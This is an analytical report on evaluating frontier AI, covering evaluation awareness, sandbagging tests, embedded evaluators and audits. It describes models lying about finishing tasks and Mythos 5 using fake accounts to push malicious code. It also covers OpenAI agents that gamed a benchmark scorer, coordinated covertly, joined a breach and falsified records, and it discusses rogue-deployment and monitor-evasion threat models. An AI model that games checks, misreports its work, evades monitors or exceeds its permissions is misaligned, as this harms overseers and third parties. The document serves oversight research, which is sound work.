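Apollo also examined the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised an alignment evaluation. It found at least moderate signs in 52% of samples from the variant with the 99.6% score, compared with 0% in the condition that gave the model no reason to fail. In some of the first variant's samples, the model explicitly called it a test of sandbagging or deception. The incentive probably led the model to recognise the test, since real users seldom tell a model that it will lose its abilities if it does well.

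A model that recognises a sandbagging test can pass by scoring well, so we would expect a high score from both an honest model and a dishonest one that recognised the test. GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of answers wrong overall. Even if every error fell among the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the error rate there would be 0.4 ÷ 48 ≈ 0.8%. It is some reassurance that the model hardly ever underperformed even where its reasoning showed little or no suspicion, though it may have recognised the test without writing so.

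Unlike the playbook, the system card reports that GPT-5.5 showed awareness in 22.1% of samples across all of Apollo's tests, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. It also reports that when Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, so its honesty about its abilities in the sandbagging test was a poor guide to whether it would report honestly on its work.

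### Three different measures of awareness

Percentages for evaluation awareness often appear side by side even though they don't measure the same thing. The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a figure for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has a lower figure for the same model, which cheema examined in November.

| Figure | Model | What the testers counted |
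|---|---|---|
| 52%, against 0% in the comparison | GPT-5.5 | Samples in one sandbagging test whose written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that the model recognised an alignment evaluation |
| 96% | Mythos 5.2, before release | Runs of one test in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated |
| 43% | Mythos 5.2 | Transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural audit in which readings of the model's internal state linked awareness to a concrete choice |

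The 96% figure is the easiest to read too much into, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test, conclude that it isn't, and carry on as before. The 43% figure is potentially more worrying, since it counts only cases in which awareness seems to have affected what the model did. The comparable figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The affected choice could still be trivial, and the 43% figure doesn't show whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse.

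cheema separates awareness from what the post calls evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not one believes one is being tested. Invariance is the property that matters for trusting a test. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude asks for it, and accepts that the model may notice tests and mention them. To measure invariance, testers have to change what the model believes about its situation and compare the results. OpenAI has done something close to this. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI found that its agents wrote markedly less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching. That is a measured effect on what the agents disclose, though not on whether they do harm.

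A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a model with this tendency would show it in 80% of tests it did not recognise as tests. If such a model never recognised tests, one clean result would lower the evaluator's estimate to about 2%. If it recognised 96% of tests and behaved well in all of those, it would show the tendency in only 0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2% of tests, and one clean result would lower the estimate only to 9.7%.

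The model's awareness of the test doesn't raise the estimate above 10%, because a harmless model could recognise the test just as often. Repeating the test might help if recognition varies by chance from run to run. In that case, a dangerous model would have about a 96% chance of showing dangerous behaviour at least once in 100 runs. But if the model recognises the test from the same clue every time, the extra runs add no information.

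Clues that tell a model it is being tested are hard to remove. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was running. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model's awareness of being tested can also prevent evaluators from reaching a conclusion. According to Ivanov, a forum contributor, Apollo cited this awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect, since more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness.

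### When a model wrongly believes it is in a test

Models also mistake real situations for tests, as in the UK institute's July incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, which was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

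In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's own researchers recreated the evaluation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

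Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model had correctly concluded that nobody was at risk. This seems right if a model can also wrongly conclude that real people are simulated. The reasoning applies less well to good behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Until somebody separates these two causes, the improvement is weak evidence about how those models will act outside a test.

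### What 300 clean runs establish

Even a test the model cannot detect has a statistical limit. Suppose a developer runs a model 300 times, each run independent, and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. At any higher rate, the developer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, and a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

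| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the test alone cannot rule out rates up to the bound. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many runs. For a failure that could kill many people, even one in a million uses may be too many, and few developers could afford the three million runs needed to rule out that rate if each run takes a model several hours.

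The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Thirty slight variations on each of ten scenarios make 300 runs, but if the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, they may provide little more information than ten independent runs.

Most importantly, the 1% bound applies to real use only if the test resembles real use. Suppose that in 96% of the 300 runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, and that a cautious evaluator disregards those runs. The remaining 12 clean runs give an upper bound of about 22%. That is probably too pessimistic, since a model may well behave as usual even when it considers whether it is being evaluated, but the 1% bound depends on assuming that it does.

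OpenAI bases some of its tests on real conversations to make them more like real use. For GPT-5.5, it took anonymised conversations with GPT-5.4, had the new model write the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of replies might violate its harassment policy before other safeguards took effect. It calls the method experimental and says the estimates sometimes have significant biases.

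Coding agents are harder to test this way because they change files and use live systems. OpenAI built a simulator to imitate the responses of outside tools, then asked GPT-5.4 to pick the genuine record from each pair of real and simulated ones. GPT-5.4 picked correctly 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In these tests, GPT-5.5 reached the second-highest level of misbehaviour in 0.01% of cases and never the highest. OpenAI limits the claim mostly to its own internal use, where the original work came from, because customers use the model differently.

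### The argument against relying on evaluations

Barnett and Thiergart, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that some of these limits will remain even with better testing, as long as evaluators judge a model's capabilities by its observed behaviour.

1. Evaluators see what a model does with the elicitation they have thought of. They have no principled way to tell whether a better method would bring out more.
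2. To assess misuse, they need only be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. This is possible in principle, since they can use versions without safeguards and can fine-tune the model, but only if nobody steals the weights.
3. To assess a misaligned model that acts by itself, they would have to be better than the model. It may be able to use abilities that they failed to find, and it may hide some on purpose.
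4. Evaluators can set traps, in which the model seems able to do harm unnoticed. A model that falls into one reveals its misalignment, but a model that doesn't may have recognised the trap.
5. Forecasts from weaker models assume that warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability. The two could appear together.
6. Evaluations therefore shouldn't be the main ground for concluding that a model is safe.

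Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators can't test for dangers nobody has imagined.

A defender of evaluations can answer that developers mostly need to know what realistic attackers could do, which, under the second step, tests can in principle settle. The UK institute's experts, working with large budgets and without the model's safeguards, are probably better than most criminals at drawing out what the model can do. But since performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, a state with more money might get more from the same model.

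Fine-tuning may counter sandbagging, because training a model on correct solutions can make it show abilities it was hiding. Barnett and Thiergart accept this approach where people can supply the solutions, but reject it for abilities beyond any human's, such as finding a kind of software flaw that nobody has discovered, because there are no examples to train on.

Anthropic's readings of internal states are a more promising reply because they don't rely only on behaviour, so the argument as stated doesn't apply to them. So far they can indicate that awareness influenced a choice, but they haven't established what the model would have done without it.

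Later evidence on forecasting is mixed. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites METR's finding that the time horizon for software work has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. Such a regular trend suggests that forecasts of general ability can be useful. But cyber capability has grown faster than earlier projections, and no one could have predicted from a general trend which checkpoint would complete Cooling Tower first.

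Events since 2024 have mostly supported Barnett and Thiergart on alignment. They warned that a model might recognise an evaluation and behave differently. Testers now routinely find that models recognise evaluations, but they have much less evidence that models behave differently as a result. This part of the argument has also become more important as capabilities have grown. Developers could once defend a release by showing that the model failed dangerous tasks, but models now pass many of those tasks, so developers have to rely on claims about safeguards and good behaviour, which testing can't prove, however many tests find no problem.

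Barnett and Thiergart still support evaluations. They propose that outside auditors test a model first, the developer test it next, and the auditors then review the developer's work. The auditors would get the same access to the model as the developer's staff. They also propose halting development when a model crosses a conservative limit, set well below the level that would be appropriate if tests were reliable. This would make it less dangerous if tests failed to elicit a model's full capabilities, but developers would still rely on tests to detect when a model had crossed the limit. Barnett and Thiergart also admit that it is uncertain how conservative the limit should be.

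## Evaluators working inside the company

Developers increasingly defend their models by pointing to safeguards and monitoring, but an outsider with only API access can check very little of these. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access as the developer's own staff to its systems, people and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

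### What an API cannot show

The risk from using a model internally depends heavily on how the company deploys it. A slight tendency to cheat is a modest problem in a model that can only edit one folder, but a serious one in a model that can start training runs or access other models' weights. Evaluators can measure the tendency remotely, but they need the company's permission settings and access records to learn what its agents can reach. Anthropic, for instance, reports that only some of its internal agents run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what they can access. An evaluator would need to be inside the company to check whether the other agents' work calls for one.

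Published figures on monitoring can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. The figure may well have been accurate for the activity it covered, but an embedded evaluator could have asked what activity it left out.

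A monitor's warning helps only if somebody reads it in time, and written procedures may not match what people do. Embedded evaluators can interview reviewers, sit in on meetings, and read logs and incident reports to see how long past warnings waited for review and what happened to them. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3. During one stage of reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%, a change that testing only the finished model would miss.

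A developer could reproduce some of its internal systems for remote evaluators, but those systems change constantly, and outsiders would have trouble verifying that a copy matched the original. Remote access also exposes sensitive material to theft if the evaluator's security is weak. In its own offices, a company can give evaluators company laptops, log what they do on them and stop them from taking away copies of sensitive material.

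Other industries have had inspectors on site for a long time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, keeps a continuous presence at US banks with assets over $500 billion. These inspectors learn the routines of one site and notice when something changes, as people hope embedded AI evaluators will. But the inspectors are government officials, and the plant or bank cannot remove them. Embedded AI evaluators have so far worked at the company's invitation, under a contract it helped to write.

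### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the broadest outside review of internal AI use so far, and METR did most of it remotely. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information on what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR added the findings of its embedded test at Anthropic.

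METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents of February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected that agents would be able to start substantially more robust deployments within months.

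METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. None of them had a right to approve that report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Three other terms limited what readers could learn:

- A company could leave silently at any point before it had approved the use of its information. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and left.
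- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some supporting detail disappeared without a note.
- METR held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

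METR openly attributes this restraint to its need for good relations with the companies. Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary good practice. Avoiding comparisons is a bigger drawback, because readers can't find out from the report which company has the weakest controls. The overall conclusion is more trustworthy than the details, because METR could state it without anyone's approval and it was unflattering to the participants.

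### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident gave outsiders a reason to look much more closely inside OpenAI. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a particular software flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

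This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but they joined in to help the group's research on cheating. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained by other means, but as far as METR understands, OpenAI had never set up that check.

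OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's suggestion, whether the benchmark contributed.

| | What the investigators had | What they did not have |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July | Origins of the behaviour in training, the quality of the safeguards, the extent of the breach, OpenAI's own investigation and repairs |
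| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board | Direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request each dataset |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters, with about $400,000 worth of free use | The unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers |
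| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers | |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms | Control over other non-public information, which OpenAI could redact; it also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning |

The visit was planned for two days. The investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set, and they revised and expanded their report each time. This is good evidence for extending an assessment when investigators find something, but the extension here depended heavily on OpenAI's willingness to invite them back.

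One weakness of the findings is that AI agents did most of the reading. Three investigators with six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. These analysis agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. They made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. METR noticed no case of lying but was not confident that it would have. Just under 10% of the relevant agent activity was also missing from the records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

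The broad account of hundreds of agents in a shared effort to cheat is well supported, but anecdotes about what individual agents were thinking are less so. The investigation did not cover why the models were disposed to do this, which is the most important question for the future. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators would need to search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed. The investigators at OpenAI could not do either.

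### The promises of September 2026

The heads of several companies endorsed embedded assessments in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI made firm commitments. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues describe the statements by Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft only as general support. In an open letter, an association of evaluators also welcomed a statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which is a weaker promise because a test through an API could satisfy it.

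Anthropic has gone further in fulfilling its commitment. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team had six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

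The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

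OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later a test of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
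| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Not all the assessors claim to have the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish any requests OpenAI declined. Apollo Research calls its own project *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the word "towards" seems meant to show that the evaluations are not yet fully embedded.

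Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

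Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets the White House pledge but falls short of Altman's, and that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Both judgements seem right. A pilot is a sensible way to begin, and Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to follow up with broader and deeper access in early 2027. Until that happens, OpenAI has only partly kept its promise.

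### Seven questions to settle in advance

Charnock and colleagues break the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. They describe their recommendations, which concern risks from internal AI use, as a starting point.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | At least all three |
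| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work; the company gives a reason for each refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | At the company's choice, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | If continuous presence isn't feasible, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
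| On what terms? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all four before starting |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least quarterly, and a published response from the company |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; government at a later stage |

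The argument for including alignment in internal evaluations is that containment has limits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face as agents become more capable. Alignment is also the most demanding of the three to assess, because evaluators may need training checkpoints, reinforcement learning environments and skills comparable to those of the company's senior researchers. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether they expect current alignment methods to hold for another three, six and twelve months.

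The most ambitious recommendation is for evaluators to stay at the company continuously. A fixed visit is easy to plan, but it may end before the evaluators understand what they are looking at, and its findings go out of date as soon as the company changes its monitoring. If the company chooses when reviews happen, it may also invite evaluators when it expects good news. A permanent team avoids these problems and can check whether a repair still works months later, but it can grow too close to the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the team's non-embedded colleagues review its findings from time to time.

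Unannounced visits are standard in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards, but they fit AI companies less well because an evaluator who needs vetting, a company laptop and an escort can't arrive without notice. A permanent team would provide much of the same benefit, because a company can't easily stage good behaviour every day.

The paper considers letting a company block publication of a report as long as the public learns that the review took place. This "exit clause" might persuade hesitant companies to take part, but a notice alone could reassure the public even when the blocked findings are alarming. The paper recommends against relying on the clause. It says companies should be able to redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but not findings they dislike, and evaluators should say whether a redaction matters to their conclusions.

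The last question, how evaluators can escalate a problem that the company refuses to fix, has received the least attention in practice. METR's public account of its March test at Anthropic describes no formal route for doing so. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings, so the test did not show what would have happened if it hadn't. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is better in this respect because it lets Transluce take disputes to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's findings unredacted.

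### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Evaluators have set out terms of their own. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. The letter asks for five things:

1. Evaluators must be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. The company may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
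2. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and redaction should be time-limited and restricted to interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
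4. Companies may not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that would survive such a dispute.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI's pilots do well on the second of these conditions and poorly on the fifth. On the third, Transluce can reach the board committee, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which is broader than the letter allows. It is unclear whether Goodfire meets the first condition. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The reported refusal is a sign of independence, but a firm that its host has recently tried to buy is in a different position from a nonprofit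 that takes no payment.

Anthropic's November redactions show a problem with the letter's third condition. Information that could speed up competitors is plausibly intellectual property, so a company could meet the condition and still remove most of the evidence. Evaluators would keep editorial control of the report, but readers would have to take its main points on trust.

### Objections and replies

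Companies worry most about trade secrets. People who work in an office overhear conversations and learn how its engineers approach problems, and no contract can make them forget it. Besides restricting access, Charnock and colleagues propose screening anything that leaves the building and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Senior US bank examiners already face a one-year ban on taking paid work from banks they have supervised. With strong enough restrictions, they argue, evaluators might in some respects be less of a risk than employees, who may be able to go straight to a rival. This is a good answer to the worry about leaks, but it does not solve the problem of publication, where protecting a secret can conflict directly with showing the evidence.

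Legal exposure is harder to dismiss, because an evaluator's notes may become evidence in a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a forensic report prepared by a security consultant. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. Agreements can require evaluators to warn the company of a legal demand and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material. Beyond that, Charnock and colleagues say, companies will largely have to bear the risk, because discovering improprieties is part of the purpose of the assessments. This is fair, but it is a reason to require the assessments of every company, since relying on goodwill would leave the most careful companies worst off.

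Very few people can do this work. METR wrote the Frontier Risk Report, investigated the Hugging Face incident, has a team at Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. Staff it embeds in a company are unavailable for testing models before release. Steady demand should attract more organisations, but training people to the level of a senior alignment researcher takes longer than a product cycle. Continuous assessment at every frontier developer is therefore probably not feasible for now. Relying on one organisation also means that any blind spot in its methods would be repeated at each company it visits.

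Dependence on the host may do more damage than any of these problems because its effects are hard to see. METR writes that during the OpenAI investigation it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to believe, but readers cannot tell what a less dependent investigator would have written. METR and Transluce refuse payment, which removes one source of pressure, but the host still controls access and, in Transluce's case, approves which staff may come. Independent funding and published terms would help, as would a commitment that the company could not withdraw after a bad report.

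A more basic doubt is whether this access produces reliable results. At OpenAI, for example, investigators had more records than they could read in their six days there. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the results are useful. When METR's team moved into Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

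Evaluators working inside a company should ideally decide which claims they will assess before the work starts. Apollo will assess four at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Evidence could count against each of these claims, so Apollo's reports should be more informative than a general account of what its staff saw. Under its terms, however, Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

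Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Such oversight requires both good evidence and someone with the power to act on it. Embedded evaluators can't halt a training run or block a release, but they can contradict the company in public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Two weeks later, with much deeper access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

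## Third-party audits

The job of a third-party auditor is to tell customers, insurers, investors and governments whether to believe a company's claims, because they will never see most of the evidence themselves. An embedded team can learn a great deal about the company but may never tell outsiders whether to believe its claims.

An audit has four elements: a claim or standard to check against, sufficient evidence, independence from whoever made the claim, and a stated judgement. A tester who reports that a model broke into a network in 3 of 10 attempts has supplied evidence without a judgement. A developer's own risk team can supply everything except independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which third parties use deep access to the company's unpublished information to verify its claims about safety and security and compare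 its conduct with relevant standards.

### Tests, compliance reviews, certificates and audits

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of check that answer different questions.

| | Checked against | Evidence | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | Often only another model's score | One model's behaviour under set conditions | What the model did |
| Compliance review | A law or the company's own policy | Mostly records of what staff did | Whether the company followed the rule |
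| Certification | A published standard, the same for every applicant | Whatever the standard lists | Whether the company passed, usually for a fixed period |
| Audit of a whole company | The company's claims about risk, and any relevant standards | Models, computers, security, staff and decisions | Whether the claims hold, and how sure the auditor is |

A compliance reviewer and an auditor could reach opposite verdicts on the same document. For example, if Anthropic publishes a risk analysis of an internal model on day 29, a compliance reviewer would find that it met its own 30-day deadline, even if the analysis is wrong. An auditor judging whether the analysis is right would need far more evidence and skill.

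Certification is cheaper and makes companies easy to compare, because every applicant is assessed against the same list. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work on AI. But a company with orderly procedures can be certified while training a very dangerous model. Certification works best when experts already agree on what a safe company does, and they don't agree on this for frontier models. Compliance reviews and certifications can both count as audits if they have all four elements, though the auditor then judges a narrower question.

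Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because risk comes from the way its software, hardware and governance interact. Their scope covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. An auditor who covers all of this in one engagement will cover each part thinly. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may specialise, as long as auditors collectively cover every part.

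### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same verdict after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. They range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditor.

| Level | Scope and duration | Access and methods | Confidence gained | Recommended for |
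|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Heavy reliance on information from the company | Findings hold if that information is accurate | All frontier AI, as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Higher, though deception could still succeed | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
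| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted | Higher again | Early pilots at the leading companies |
| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | Methods that would expose concealment | Auditors can rule out deception large enough to matter | Later pilots, once the methods exist |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, so most developers would have to do more than they do now to meet even this baseline. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

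The main obstacle to AAL-4 is that an auditor can't tell from a set of records whether the set is complete. If a company hands over the logs of its declared training runs, the auditor would need an independent measure of how much work the company's chips had done, and a way to compare it with the logs, to detect an undeclared run. The auditor would also need proof that the model under test is the one employees use. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs might eventually provide some of this. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to analyse material that is too sensitive to show to a human auditor. This would help keep the material secret, but someone would have to check the AI's work, which proved difficult in METR's investigation at OpenAI.

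AAL-4 is stricter than the standard that financial audits meet. Accountants offer "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts are free of serious misstatement, but managers who collude to forge records can still deceive them. For most purposes, AAL-2 combined with legal penalties for lying to auditors would probably be enough. Stricter audits are most justified when a company would gain a great deal from cheating, as it might if rival developers had all agreed to slow down.

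Brundage and colleagues also propose that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk five times since October 2025, and no other developer's arguments have had comparable public scrutiny for as long. For its first review, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the public version left out anything important. Anthropic's claim also covered future models within a stated scope. METR later acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer that set out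 to game the review.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. Besides Anthropic's evidence, it could draw on its own measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from tests it hadn't yet released.

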